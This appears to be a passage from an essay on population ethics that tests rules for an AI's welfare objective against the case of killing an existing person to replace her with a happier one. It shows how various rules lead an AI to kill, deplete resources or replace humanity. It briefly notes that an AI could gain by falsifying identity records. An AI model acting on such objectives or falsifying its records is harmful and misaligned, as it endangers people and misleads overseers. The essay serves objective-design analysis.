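The main example in *Life Extension versus Replacement* compares two outcomes with the same welfare per year. In replacement, five billion people live for 100 years, and then another five billion live for 100 years. In extension, the first five billion live for 200 years. If the first group has $n$ people, a century of life contains welfare $w$, and $c$ is subtracted once per life, then replacement scores $2n(w - c)$ and extension scores $n(2w - c)$, which is higher by $nc$.

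Arrhenius thinks most people would welcome that result but not the reason for it. The rule favours putting a given amount of welfare into as few lives as possible, and longer lives are only one way to do that. It ranks thousand-year lives above twice as many five-hundred-year lives, although Broome himself wasn't sure that giving a 100-year-old another century would be better than adding a new person who lives for a century. The rule also ranks a few long lives of terrible suffering above a larger number of shorter ones, even if the long lives contain somewhat more suffering in total.

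The critical-level rule can conflict with the intuition it was meant to capture. Suppose two parents can either extend their existing child's life and have a second child who will live briefly, or let the first child die early and have a different second child who will live long. Each option produces one long life and one short life, so the critical-level score is the same. Arrhenius expects most people to choose the first option, since then nobody is worse off than they could have been. An AI that scores lives without tracking whose they are would not share that preference, and would cut the existing child's life short if a new child would gain even slightly more from those years.

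His decisive objection concerns how high $c$ must be. Suppose a couple's only child will enjoy eighty very good years if they have no more children. If they have another, the new child will get eighty such years and the first will get forty-one. Measured in very good years, the options score 80 − $c$ and 121 − 2$c$, so the rule protects the first child only if $c$ is above 41.

If $c$ is 42, a life of forty very good years counts as −2. A tormented life, as bad as fifty-eight very good years are good, counts as −58 − 42 = −100. Adding fifty-one people with forty very good years each lowers the total by 102, so adding the one tormented person scores better. Arrhenius calls this the *Sadistic Conclusion*. It follows from any positive critical level, however many people suffer and however badly, because enough good lives just below $c$ always score worse.

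Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2001), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Population Ethics*, accept this result for two reasons. First, the rule ranks good lives above bad ones for any fixed number of people, and the order reverses only when many more people are added at a level the rule treats as too low. Second, if average welfare across everyone who ever lives is above $c$ in any available option, it is also above $c$ in the best option, so an agent that picks the best option will never end up in a world where every life is bad.

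The second reason doesn't cover the case of the fifty-one. Suppose ten billion people will live far above the critical level whatever the AI does, and its only choice is which newcomers to add. The average stays above $c$ either way, and the AI still picks the tormented life. The happy majority doesn't affect the choice, because under this rule anyone whose welfare is the same under both options drops out of the comparison.

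A *critical range* avoids the problem by replacing the single level with a band. According to *Population Ethics*, a chapter of an online textbook on utilitarianism, adding a life inside the band makes the world neither better nor worse, nor exactly as good as before. In the usual formulation, one outcome is better than another only if it is better at every critical level in the band. With a band from 0 to 30, the objective doesn't rank the two routes in Ann's case, because killing her is better at levels below 2 and sparing her is better at levels above 2.

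### Counting what people lose

*Comparativism*, the other proposal Arrhenius tests, is based on the complaint that Ann could make. It holds that an outcome is worse if people in it are worse off than they could have been. An outcome's value is its total welfare minus a penalty for these losses, and never existing doesn't count as a loss. This concern for particular people comes from person-affecting views, but Comparativism still counts total welfare.

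Ann could have had 40 but gets 20 in route B, so she loses 20. If the score falls by $h$ points for each unit lost, B scores 42 − 20$h$, and any $h$ above 0.1 is enough to save her. At $h$ = 1, B drops to 22, and Bea would need more than 20 a year to reverse the result. Route C keeps its 42, because Ann could not have lived longer there. Comparativism therefore scores B and C differently, which no rule based only on a list of lifetime totals can do. But it does so because of the options available, not because the AI kills Ann in B. If the AI could have cured Ann's illness and did nothing, she would lose the same 20.

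The simplest version, which compares outcomes two at a time, goes round in a circle. Arrhenius imagines three groups and three outcomes:

| Outcome | Group X | Group Y | Group Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 5 | absent |
| Second | absent | 10 | 5 |
| Third | 5 | absent | 10 |

Each of the three outcomes contains 15 units of welfare. Group Y is worse off in the first than in the second, so the second is better. By the same reasoning, the third is better than the second, and the first is better than the third. Arrhenius avoids this cycle by measuring each group's loss against the best it could have had in any available outcome. At $h$ = 1, all three outcomes then score 10. But the ranking now depends on which outcomes are available. If we add a fourth outcome in which only group X exists, with 15 units of welfare, the third outcome's score falls to 5 while the second's stays at 10. Arrhenius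 replies that an outcome can include the situation it belongs to, much as Sen's comprehensive outcomes do.

His next case is harder to accept. Suppose the same people could have 10 each or 8 each, or different people could have 7 each. After the penalty, the outcome at 8 scores only 6 per person, so it ranks below the outcome at 7, where everybody is worse off than the people at 8. An agent that could choose 10 would never have to choose between 8 and 7. But if 10 is a long shot, it can still make the safe option of 8 look wrong. Arrhenius's best remedy is to measure losses in expected welfare. A one-in-ten chance of 10, with nothing otherwise, is worth 1, so people who get a certain 8 have lost nothing.

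Other problems remain after this change. In his energy policy case, a country can adopt a technology that lengthens present lives but produces waste that shortens future ones. If it refuses, different people will be born, and they will live as long as the present generation. Suppose adopting the technology gives present people a welfare of 12 and future people 8, while refusing gives everybody 10. For one person from each generation, both options total 20, but refusing leaves the present person 2 worse off. Subtracting that loss brings refusing down to 18, so adopting wins. It would still win if the future person's welfare fell to 7, even though the average life would then be shorter and welfare less equal than under refusal. That is an odd result for a view meant to support long lives.

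Enough new people can outweigh any finite penalty for losses. Arrhenius compares two outcomes. In the first, ten people have long lives worth 10 each, for a total of 100. In the second, the same ten have short lives worth 1 each, and two hundred new people also have lives worth 1 each. The ten contribute 10 − 90 = −80, where 90 is the penalty for the welfare they lost, and the new people contribute 200, so the second outcome scores 120. A designer could prevent this by giving losses absolute priority over total welfare, but then a single pinprick for one existing person would outweigh the difference between wonderful and barely tolerable lives for any number of future people. Arrhenius concludes that a heavy penalty has unacceptable consequences and a light one gives little support to life extension, and he finds it hard to see an acceptable middle ground.

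His argument is strong against Comparativism as a complete theory of value. But Comparativism guards against replacement better than critical levels do, because its penalty grows with what the victim loses. At $h$ = 1, Bea's 11 a year never outweighs the 10 a year Ann would have had, however many years both have ahead. The example of the two hundred newcomers shows the limit of this safeguard, which compares one life with one life, while an AI might be able to trade one life for twenty.

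### Averaging over everyone who has ever lived

Whether welfare is counted by moments or by whole lives matters most clearly for averages. If two neighbours have welfare of 10 and 6 a year, painlessly killing the second raises average welfare among people now alive from 8 to 10. Blackorby and colleagues point out that average utilitarianism recommends such killings when applied to single periods but not when applied to lifetime totals. If both neighbours live for four years, their lifetime totals are 40 and 24, an average of 32. If the AI kills the second halfway through, the totals are 40 and 12, and the average falls to 26 because the victim still counts as one of the two people.

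If Ann and Bea are the only people who ever live, lifetime averaging gives 40 for route A and 21 for route B. Replacement raises the average only if Bea's total exceeds Ann's remaining welfare by more than the average that would result from letting Ann live. The rules compare as follows, where $r$ = 20 is again the welfare Ann would still have had:

| Rule for combining lives | Route A | Route B | Replacement wins if Bea's life exceeds | Per year |
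|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 40 | 42 | $r$ = 20 | 10 |
| Critical level of 5 | 35 | 32 | $r + c$ = 25 | 12.5 |
| Comparativism, $h$ = 1 | 40 | 22 | $r(1 + h)$ = 40 | 20 |
| Lifetime average | 40 | 21 | $r$ + average = 60 | 30 |

In a LessWrong thread also called *Life Extension versus Replacement*, a commenter independently proposed a similar rule, which averages welfare over everyone who has ever existed and counts the dead as zero. If twenty people are born, ten die and the other ten have a welfare of 50 each, the average is 25. Another user objected that a happy stranger who lived for ten years on a distant planet could make the universe worse by lowering its average. The commenter called this "a pretty solid criticism" and later suggested counting all the welfare the dead had while alive, which turns the proposal into lifetime averaging.

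The last row of the table looks impressive only because Ann's world has so few people in it. In a populated world, the average lifetime welfare of everyone else acts as the critical level, so whether killing Ann raises the overall average depends on how well past people's lives went. If very many people have already lived and their lifetime welfare averaged less than about 2, killing Ann for Bea's sake would raise it.

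Blackorby and colleagues use Euclid to show that ranking outcomes by average lifetime welfare can make a choice depend on someone it cannot affect. In their example, a parent can spend resources on a disabled child, giving the parent a lifetime welfare of 6 and the child 5, or have a second child instead, giving the parent 6, the first child 0 and the second 6. If Euclid's welfare was 4, the averages including him are 5 and 4, so helping the child is better. If it was −10, they are 1/3 and 1/2, so having the second child is better. Critical-level utilitarianism instead subtracts a fixed level $c$ from each person's lifetime welfare and adds up the results. Euclid then contributes the same amount to both totals, and helping the child is better whenever $c$ exceeds 1.

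Averaging can also favour adding a person whose welfare is negative. If two people have welfare of 6 and −14, their average is −4, so adding a third person at −2 raises it. A designer could switch to total welfare whenever the average is negative, one of the restricted rules that Blackorby and colleagues examine. Even then, Euclid's welfare could still decide the case of the disabled child.

### The order of events within a life

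So far, we have treated Ann's lifetime welfare as the sum of her years. Velleman's rising and declining lives cast doubt on this. In *The Significance of a Life's Shape*, Dorsey (2015) states the hypothesis that, roughly, lives are better when momentary well-being rises over time. A designer could build this in by giving later years more weight. *Well-Being and Time* argues that no such formula would be enough.

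Velleman argues that later events change the meaning of earlier ones. In one example, a politician toils for years and then either wins high office or wins the lottery and retires. Each year might contain the same welfare on both paths, but only the election makes the years of toil worthwhile. In another, ten bad years of marriage lead either to a happy marriage with the same partner or to divorce and a happy second marriage. Velleman thinks the first life can be better even if both contain the same welfare each day. If so, the value of a life can't be calculated from yearly welfare figures, however they are weighted. An objective would need a record of what happened and how the events were connected.

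This could help Ann, because her 20 in route B might overstate the value of a life that stopped in the middle of its projects. But it could also count against her. Velleman compares deciding when to die to deciding how to end a story, and says a person may rationally be willing to die even with a few more good weeks or months ahead. He is describing the person's own attitude, but an AI that scored lives by their stories could make the same judgement on Ann's behalf and kill her at what it took to be a fitting moment.

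Velleman assumes that a cow cannot think of itself as lasting through time, and so cannot care about its life as a whole. He concludes that the cow's good moments do not add up to anything and that death cannot harm it. If he is right, the cow has no lifetime total, so lifetime accounting gives an AI no reason to prefer keeping one cow alive to replacing it with another.

### Who is who, and who has already been born

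Velleman's connections hold within a single life, and the rules that penalise replacement don't require similar connections between lives. The list (20, 22) doesn't show whether Bea lived before, after or alongside Ann, yet with a critical level of 5 it ranks below a single life of 40. An objective can therefore penalise replacement without recording the order in which people lived.

Counting welfare by whole lives requires knowing where one life ends and another begins. A critical level can still be applied through a running total that adds each year's welfare and subtracts $c$ at every birth. Route A still scores 40 − 5 and route B still scores 42 − 10. The step from year two to year three must show that the occupant is a new person, but calculating the reward for that step requires no memory of earlier steps.

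Starting the calculation partway through is riskier. Suppose the AI reconsiders at the end of year two and scores only the future. If it treats Ann and Bea alike, as two possible people with two years ahead of them, it gets 20 − 5 = 15 for Ann and 22 − 5 = 17 for Bea, and kills Ann. If it takes into account that Ann has already been born and subtracts the 5 only for new lives, Ann's future is worth 20 and Bea's 17, so it lets Ann live.

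Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson prove in *Intertemporally Consistent Population Ethics* (1996) that any timeless ranking must imply the Repugnant Conclusion if it is to agree with evaluations made in each period, or with evaluations that look only at present and future welfare. In *Temporal Consistency* (2013), they therefore give up both kinds of consistency. They prefer a principle that ignores people whose lives are over in every option, such as Euclid, but takes account of people whose lives are over in some options and continue in others, such as Ann.

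How much history an AI's state must include depends on the rule. With a plain critical level, the state must include who has already been born. If the rule takes the square root of each person's total welfare, the value of another year for Ann depends on her total so far, so the state must include that too. Lifetime averaging requires the number of people who have ever lived and their average welfare, and Comparativism also requires the welfare each person could have had.

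All of them fail if the record of identities is wrong. If the AI's records list Ann and Bea as one person, route B counts as a single life of 42. With a critical level of 5, it scores 37, two points more than leaving Ann alive, so an AI that could make Bea pass for Ann would have a reason to do so.

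## Comparing outcomes person by person, and the non-identity problem

Person-affecting views compare outcomes by the complaints individuals have about them, such as Ann's complaint about route B. These views require that an outcome be better or worse for someone, but Arrhenius (2003), in *The Person-Affecting Restriction, Comparativism, and the Moral Status of Potential People*, shows that this requirement leaves much open. It might mean only that everything valuable belongs to individuals, so that beautiful scenery and equality have no value of their own. Total utilitarianism satisfies the requirement on that reading, yet still recommends killing Ann.

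Arrhenius's stronger version has two clauses. First, if one outcome is better than another, it is better for at least one individual. Second, if an outcome is better for someone and worse for no one, it is better. For Ann and Bea, the ranking depends on whether existing can be better for Bea than never existing. If it can, killing Ann makes her worse off by 20 and Bea better off by 22. Neither clause settles that conflict, and adding up the gains and losses again favors killing by two points. If it can't, route A is better for Ann and worse for nobody, so the second clause ranks it above B.

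Arrhenius quotes Broome's argument that living can't be better for a person than never having lived. If living were better for Bea, then never having lived would have been worse for her. But if she had never lived, there would have been no Bea for it to be worse for. Ann's safety therefore depends on a claim about people who never exist, and the fact that somebody killed her plays no part in the argument.

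### Whose welfare counts

A more direct way to protect Ann is to tell the AI whose welfare to count. *Week 3*, a set of Oxford teaching notes, distinguishes three rules. *Presentism* counts the people who exist now, on the grounds that our contemporaries make up our "moral club". *Necessitarianism* counts the people who will exist whatever the agent chooses. *Actualism* counts everyone who ever exists in the outcome the agent actually chooses, on the grounds that merely possible people have no interests to protect.

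Suppose the AI decides at the end of year two, and scores 0 for anyone who is absent from an outcome.

| Who counts | Route A | Route B | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alive now (Ann) | 40 | 20 | Spare Ann |
| People who exist in both routes (Ann) | 40 | 20 | Spare Ann |
| People in the chosen outcome, if the AI spares Ann (Ann) | 40 | 20 | Sparing her was right |
| People in the chosen outcome, if the AI kills Ann (Ann and Bea) | 40 | 42 | Killing her was right |

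Neither presentism nor necessitarianism counts Bea's welfare, so Ann would be safe even if Bea could live for a thousand years at 1,000 a year. None of the rules for combining lifetime totals could guarantee that. Presentism and necessitarianism differ over future people who will exist whatever the AI does. Suppose a child called Cal will be born next year in every outcome. Necessitarianism counts his welfare, but presentism ignores it, so under presentism the AI could accept a lifetime of pain for Cal to make one afternoon slightly nicer for Ann.

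Under actualism, whatever the AI does turns out to be right. An AI planning ahead would have to predict its own choice before it knew whom to count, and if it expected to kill Ann, it would count Bea and conclude that it should kill Ann. An actualist who accepts Broome's argument can avoid this by refusing to compare Bea's life with her not existing. Then only Ann's welfare can be compared across the two routes, and killing her is wrong whether or not the AI does it.

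### Depletion

The *non-identity problem* arises because it is easy to change who will exist. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* explains, a different egg or sperm would presumably have produced a different person, and a split-second delay can change which sperm reaches the egg. The philosopher Derek Parfit asks how many of us could claim that we would have been born even if nobody had invented railways and cars.

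In Parfit's best-known case, a community can conserve its natural resources or deplete them. Depletion makes life slightly better for the next two centuries and much worse after that. The choice also affects who meets whom and when they have children, so the two policies eventually lead to entirely different populations. The table simplifies this to three groups of equal size and shows lifetime welfare per person.

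| Group | Conserve | Deplete |
|---|---|---|
| People alive now | 40 | 42 |
| Later people who exist only if we conserve | 40 | never exist |
| Later people who exist only if we deplete | never exist | 15 |

Depletion seems clearly wrong, but it is hard to identify anyone it wrongs. The people who live at 15 have lives worth living and would not have existed under conservation. An AI that counts only existing people would deplete the resources because those people gain 2 each. It would do the same if the later people got 1 instead of 15. Necessitarianism also favors depletion, because neither later group exists under both policies. Either choice is again acceptable under actualism.

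A powerful AI would have this licence in almost all of its choices. Gustafsson and Kosonen observe in *Prudential Longtermism* that each of our acts has ripple effects that change who will exist. If existing can't be better or worse for someone than not existing, it seems that we can improve the lives only of people who are already alive, and perhaps of those who will exist very soon. Cases like Cal's are rare, and necessitarianism has the same implications as presentism for the distant future.

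An exception arises if people alive now could still be alive in the distant future. Gustafsson and Kosonen calculate that if medicine stopped ageing and the yearly risk of death stayed at 0.13 percent, roughly that of an American aged 30, life expectancy would be about 770 years. For someone who would otherwise live another 50 years, an 8 percent chance of such a treatment working is enough to put most of her expected remaining years more than a century away. A presentist AI might then conserve resources for her sake. It would still give no weight to anyone born later, so it could use up everything keeping the present population alive.

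Very long lives also make it harder to tell who counts as an existing person. Thornley (2023), in *Papers in Population Ethics*, uses personal identity to argue against person-affecting views. Suppose that, instead of killing Ann, the AI alters her memories and character a little each week until she is exactly like Bea. If she is still Ann, she has one life worth 42 and has gained from the change. If she isn't, Ann has lost 20, as in route B. A tiny difference in how far the process went could change whether Ann has gained or lost. Thomas (2016), in *Topics in Population Ethics*, explores the idea that psychological connectedness, which comes in degrees, is what matters. That could make the loss gradual, but the AI would then need to measure how strongly each person is connected to her own future.

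### The asymmetry

An AI that counts only existing people gives no weight to the happiness or misery of anyone it creates. It would create a thousand minds in constant agony if doing so improved Ann's life by a hundredth of a point. Necessitarianism doesn't help, because it counts only people who exist in every outcome, and the AI could choose not to create those minds.

Many defenders of these views therefore add the *procreation asymmetry*, which says that it is bad to create people whose lives are bad for them, but not good to create people whose lives are good for them. Arrhenius tests this on a harsher version of his energy policy case, in which the waste makes later people's lives miserable. A strict person-affecting view favours the policy without the asymmetry and opposes it with the asymmetry, but only if the later lives are not worth living. If they are barely worth living, the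 view again favours the policy for its small benefit to present people, so the asymmetry gives no reason to avoid depletion.

The asymmetry is also hard to justify. Broome's argument that existing can't be better for someone than never existing also implies that it can't be worse. *Population Ethics* describes a way to avoid this by saying that a life of unrelenting suffering is bad for the person who lives it, without comparing it to anything. By the same reasoning, a happy life is good for the person who lives it, and counting both could lead back to the total view. A designer could instead write the asymmetry into the objective as an extra rule, without justifying it.

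That extra rule can favor killing people who are already alive. Suppose Ann's life will be worth 40 if she survives and 20 if the AI kills her now. If she survives, a thousand later people will have lives worth 40 and three will have lives worth −10. If she is killed, nobody will come after her. An objective that counts Ann's welfare plus any bad lives scores sparing her at 40 − 30 = 10 and killing her at 20. The AI therefore kills Ann to prevent three bad lives, because its objective ignores the thousand good ones. The same calculation favors killing all of humanity, since any long future will probably contain some lives of terrible suffering.

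Meacham's *Person-Affecting Views and Saturating Counterpart Relations* defends a view that includes the asymmetry, and replies to a milder objection, that the view would require us to stop having children. Meacham suspects that our reaction to this case draws on unrelated beliefs, such as a right to have children or the value of the species. He also points out that refusing to have a child changes the future too, and that there is no reason to expect less harm from refusing. This second reply is fair for a couple deciding whether to have a baby, but it fails for an AI that could end every life at once, because nobody would be left to be harmed afterward.

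### Accepting depletion, or adding impersonal value

Some philosophers accept that depletion is not wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's main examples are David Heyd and David Boonin. Boonin thinks the intuition that it is wrong comes from confusing being badly off with having been made worse off. In ordinary life, when people are badly off, somebody has often made them worse off, so we suspect the same in unusual cases where nobody has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that philosophers who clearly distinguish the two still think depletion is wrong.

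Comparing outcomes person by person could lead us to accept more than depletion. In *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, Parfit imagines that we discover a way to live for a thousand years that leaves us unable to have children. Everyone chooses the long life, and human history ends when they die. He asks whether that would be bad. An AI that counted only existing people would have every reason to offer the treatment. Thomas describes a grimmer choice, in which the Earth will painlessly vaporise next year unless everyone now alive endures a period of suffering slightly worse than death. Enduring it would secure a thousand more generations. If we have no moral reason to ensure that future people exist, we should accept annihilation.

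The obvious alternative is to count both people's complaints and the total amount of welfare. Parfit thought the non-identity problem showed that a complete theory could not be person-affecting. Another of his cases supports giving some weight to impersonal value. A health service can afford one of two programmes, each of which would result in a thousand fewer children with a certain disability. The first cures the condition during pregnancy. The second advises women to wait two months before conceiving, so that they have different, healthy children. Parfit considers the programmes equally good, although only the first makes any particular child better off. But none of these children is partway through a life, so one can agree with Parfit here and still object to killing Ann.

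How far would a mixture protect her? Suppose an objective counts existing people's welfare in full and multiplies new people's welfare by a weight $w$. In the depletion case, conserving costs present people 2 and gains 25 for later people, so the AI conserves if

$$25w > 2, \quad\text{that is,}\quad w > 0.08.$$

The AI would kill Ann to make room for Bea if $22w > 20$, which requires $w$ to exceed about 0.91. With a weight of 0.5, it therefore conserves the resources and spares Ann. But if Ann's death made room for two people like Bea, their combined 44 would count as 22, and the AI would kill her. Lowering the weight only raises the number of successors needed for the AI to kill Ann. At 0.1, the lowest round figure that still prevents depletion, ten are enough.

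The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy criticizes mixed theories because they generally don't specify how to balance their values, which makes them impossible to test. An AI's objective would have to specify that balance, and with any fixed positive weight on impersonal value, the value of new people could outweigh harm to existing people if the AI can create enough of them.

### Matching people across outcomes

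*Wide* person-affecting views hold that a later person can have a complaint even if conservation would have led to someone else existing instead of her. Meacham's view, one of the most carefully specified, matches people across outcomes as *counterparts*, who stand in for each other when the outcomes are compared. Each person's *peak* is the highest lifetime welfare that she or a counterpart has in any available outcome, with absence scored as 0. The harm in an outcome is the total amount by which the people who exist in it fall short of their peaks. An option is permissible if no other option does less harm.

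Four conditions determine who is whose counterpart:

1. Nobody has two counterparts in the same outcome, and no two people share one.
2. Someone who was alive before the choice has a counterpart with exactly the same past.
3. As many people as possible have counterparts.
4. If several pairings satisfy the first three conditions, the AI uses one that gives the least harm for the outcome it is assessing.

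In the depletion case, each present person is their own counterpart, and the third condition makes the two later groups counterparts of each other. Conserving does 2 units of harm per present person, while depleting does 25 per later person, so the AI must conserve. In route B, Ann is her own counterpart and falls 20 short of her peak. Bea has no counterpart, so her peak is her own 22 and she loses nothing. Route A does no harm, so the AI must choose it and spare Ann.

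The feature that prevents depletion can also require the AI to kill people so that happier ones replace them. Suppose that if Ann lives, ten later people will have 40 each. If the AI kills her, ten different later people will have 44 each. Sparing Ann does 10 × 4 = 40 units of harm, because each later person falls 4 short of a counterpart. Killing her does only 20 units of harm, so the AI must kill her. On a larger scale, the same reasoning favours killing everyone alive so that happier artificial beings can take the place of future human generations. A presentist AI would refuse, but it would also deplete the resources.

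This conflict is the main difficulty for a person-affecting objective. Replacing humanity and conserving resources both lead to happier people existing later instead of others who would have existed. A view that treats unborn people as interchangeable can explain why we should conserve. To prevent replacement as well, it must give enough extra protection to people already alive, but Meacham's sum of harms gives them no extra weight.

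The view may also no longer be person-affecting. The two later groups don't need to have anything in common except that each fills a gap in the other's outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of whether such proposals are person-affecting in name only, and really explain wrongness by what is bad for the world. Meacham grants that the complaint is reasonable, but thinks a view that solves Parfit's problems is interesting whatever we call it.

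Meacham's view is option-dependent because each person's peak depends on which options are available. If an AI can create either nobody or someone with a welfare of 5, both options are permissible. If it could also give that person 10, creating her with 5 becomes wrong, while creating nobody remains permissible. Critics regard this as irrational, and an agent whose rankings shift like this may be open to a money pump, a series of trades that leaves it worse off by its own standards.

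Meacham replies that we need such shifts to explain some strong intuitions. Suppose outcome A has ten people at welfare level 10, B has the same ten at 10 plus ten more at 5, and C has all twenty at 9. Most people would permit either A or B, prefer C to B, and prefer A to C. No fixed ranking can match all three judgments, but Meacham's view does. When all three outcomes are available, his view assigns 0 units of harm to A, 40 to B and 10 to C, so A is the one to choose.

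Option-dependence produces a much less attractive result when an AI can choose between two good futures. Suppose it can create two people with welfare levels of 10 and 5, create the same two people with 9 and 7, or create nobody. The first option does 2 units of harm, since the person at 5 could have had 7. The second does 1, since the person at 9 could have had 10. Creating nobody does none, so the AI must create nobody, even though all the lives it could create would be good. Thornley calls a problem of this kind *improvable-life avoidance* and examines it in two recent theories of the asymmetry. An AI would face it constantly, because a capable planner can nearly always think of another way to distribute the benefits.

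### Complaints that rest on rights

Another reply denies that an act must make someone worse off to wrong them. The philosopher Gregory Kavka imagined a couple who contract to conceive a child and sell it into slavery for $50,000. The child would never have existed without the contract, and its life is worth living despite the slavery. On a rights-based account, the couple still wrong the child, because everyone has a right not to be born a slave. James Woodward compares this to an airline agent who refuses to sell a man a ticket because of his race. If the plane then crashes and kills everyone aboard, the refusal saved the man's life but still violated his right.

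Parfit objected that people who are glad to exist would waive such a right, so an agent could assume their consent in advance, as a surgeon does with an unconscious patient. The account may also imply that too many acts are wrong. An enslaved couple who have a child certain to be a slave seem to violate the same right, yet few people would blame them. Focusing on exploitation avoids this problem, since the couple exploit nobody. But it is then unclear why depletion is wrong when present people gain nothing from it.

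Rights also set a threshold, and depletion can do damage even when everyone stays above it. If later people have a right to a life worth at least 20, giving them lives worth 15 wrongs them, but giving them lives worth 21 doesn't, even though conservation would have produced people with lives worth nearly twice as much.

The rights-based account works better for Ann than for the people at 15. She already exists, she has not waived any rights, and a right against being killed doesn't weaken as the number of people like Bea grows. The account also distinguishes her murder from her death by illness without relying on what else the AI could have done, which welfare comparisons cannot do.

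### Options and histories

Necessitarianism, Comparativism and Meacham's view all compare what people get with what they could have got. This comparison depends on the available options rather than on history, though the two are easy to confuse because they coincide in Ann's case. Nobody can undo a birth, so everyone already alive exists in every outcome still available. Necessitarianism therefore counts Ann because she exists in all the options, whereas presentism counts her because she has been born and is still alive.

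They differ when the same events happen with different options available. Under Comparativism, dying of an illness counts as a loss of 20 for Ann if the AI had a cure it never used, and as no loss if there was no cure. Yet the record of who lived, who died and what the AI did could be the same in both cases.

They also differ when the options are the same but the past is different. At the start of year three, Ann is dead, and the AI can create Bea or leave the place empty. Ann's lifetime total is 20 whichever it does, so she doesn't affect the person-affecting comparison, even if the AI killed her rather than an illness. The no-credit rule does distinguish the two cases. A person-affecting AI would start looking after Bea once she existed, unlike an AI that follows the no-credit rule, but it counts the killing only while it can still spare Ann. If a software fault or another AI has already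 killed her, her death doesn't affect its later comparisons.

Timing matters before Ann's birth too. Suppose that on the first day the AI can choose only between routes A and B. Ann exists in both, so necessitarianism counts her and rejects B. Now add the option of creating nobody. Ann no longer exists in every outcome, so necessitarianism permits a plan to create her, kill her after two years and put Bea in her place. Presentism permits it too, since nobody exists on the first day. Once Ann is alive, both views rule out killing her. An AI that reconsiders its plans would then let her live, but one that had irrevocably set the plan in motion on the first day would kill her.

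Meacham's view depends slightly on history, because one of its conditions pairs people who are already alive with counterparts who have the same past. If the AI decides after Ann's birth, that condition pairs her with herself, and killing her does 20 units of harm however well Bea's life goes. If the AI decides before her birth, that condition doesn't apply. Suppose Bea's life would be worth 50. The fourth condition then pairs Bea with the Ann of route A, who gets 40, and leaves the short-lived Ann of route B without a counterpart. Route B then does no harm, so the AI may choose it.

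A designer who builds presentism into an AI therefore has to decide which time counts as the present. One option is to fix a list of everyone alive on the day the AI starts work. The objective can then be an ordinary running total of those people's welfare, but it will protect nobody after little more than a century unless medicine extends their lives. The other option is to add people to the list as they are born. The AI will then protect Bea once she exists, but it will give her no weight before then, and it may try to prevent her birth if she would later compete with Ann for its help.

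## Whether persons are replaceable, and whether the wrong lies in the act

A list of everyone alive today protects Ann because her name is on it, but killing her is presumably wrong for a reason that has more to do with Ann herself. In his 1979 book *Practical Ethics*, Peter Singer suggested that the reason is her desire to go on living. In his view, beings that cannot have such a desire are replaceable and persons are not.

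### Singer's line between persons and other animals

The argument that individuals are replaceable began in discussions of eating meat. Leslie Stephen, a Victorian essayist, wrote that nobody has more to gain from the demand for bacon than the pig, because pigs would not exist without it. In *Taking Life*, Singer (2011) states the underlying assumption that a farmer who kills one pig makes up for it by breeding another, as long as the new pig's life is as pleasant as the rest of the first pig's life would have been. On the total view, animals are rather like receptacles, and breaking one does no harm if its contents are moved to another without spilling.

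Singer accepts that beings are replaceable if they are conscious but not self-aware, because they have no wishes about tomorrow. If such an animal dies in its sleep and a new one wakes up in its place, their experiences together are the same as those of one animal sleeping and waking. But Ann has plans, and Bea's birth does nothing to fulfil them. This reasoning belongs to *preference utilitarianism*, which aims to satisfy preferences rather than produce happiness.

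According to *Peter Singer on Why Persons are Irreplaceable* (1995), Singer at first tentatively suggested a simpler division, applying the total view to beings without self-awareness and necessitarianism, which he called the "prior existence" view, to persons. He dropped this in the second edition, hoping that preference utilitarianism could distinguish the two groups with one theory that applied to both.

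Whether a being is replaceable doesn't depend on its species. Singer imagines parents who order a clone of each newborn child as a future organ donor, altered so that its mind never develops beyond an infant's. The clones live happily until surgeons painlessly kill them. He argues that anyone who accepts Stephen's argument about pigs must accept this practice too, unless they favour humans simply for being human.

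The line is not sharp either. Lori Gruen objected that a cow walking towards greener grass has an aim that death would prevent her from achieving. In his reply, in the National Humanities Center's *Comments on: Taking Life: Animals* (2011), Singer grants that beings anticipate the future to different degrees, and that killing is more serious when they see further ahead. An AI that applied his view would have to estimate how far ahead each possible victim can plan.

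### Hart's challenge and the moral ledger

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart reviewed the first edition and doubted that preferences could protect persons. He asked why, if other people's preferences can outweigh even a desire to live, "new preferences created to take their place" can't do the same. Suppose an AI can either satisfy Ann's wants for the next two years, which have a total strength of 20, or replace her with Bea and satisfy Bea's, which would have a strength of 22. Adding up satisfied preferences favors replacing Ann by two points, as before.

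Singer answers that we don't make ourselves thirsty just because there is plenty of water. On his *debit view*, creating a want enters a debit in a moral ledger, and satisfying it only cancels the debit.

| Route | Ann's wants | Bea's wants | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: Ann lives on | −20 + 20 | none | 0 |
| B: the AI replaces Ann | −20 | −22 + 22 | −20 |

The balance for route B never rises above −20, however many people like Bea the AI creates, because a new life can at best break even. The ledger also gives a reason for the procreation asymmetry, since a miserable child leaves debits that nothing cancels.

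Everyone dies with some wants unmet, so even a very good life leaves a small debit. Singer himself points out that this implies it would have been better if nobody had ever been born. An AI that scored lives this way could also have the asymmetry's reason to kill Ann, except that good lives would now count against sparing her as well as bad ones. If a thousand people would come after her, each leaving wants of strength 1 unmet, sparing her would create a debit of 1,000, while killing her would create one of only 20.

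Singer finds this consequence hard to believe. He compares a universe without conscious beings to one full of people who love, do fulfilling work and create great art, but cannot satisfy all their desires. The second seems obviously better to him. He therefore adds a kind of value that doesn't depend on anyone's preferences, but admits it is not easy to say how to weigh the two kinds against each other.

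In the National Humanities Center discussion, Leslie Francis pointed out that for a utilitarian, larger credits can surely outweigh a debit. Singer agreed. He had meant only that an equally good new life doesn't make up for a killing, and he accepted that his argument doesn't rule out replacing someone with a being whose life is much better. So his argument rules out replacing Ann with a Bea who gets 10 a year, but perhaps not with one who gets 100.

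R. G. Frey raised a problem that doesn't involve replacement. If millions of people intensely want you dead, a theory that weighs desires by their strength has to weigh theirs. Singer replied that even a sadist's desires count at the most basic level, but that society does better to give them no weight in everyday decisions. The debit view gives an AI no reason to create people who want Ann dead, but if somebody else creates them, killing her would cancel their debits.

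### McMahan's case against the debit view

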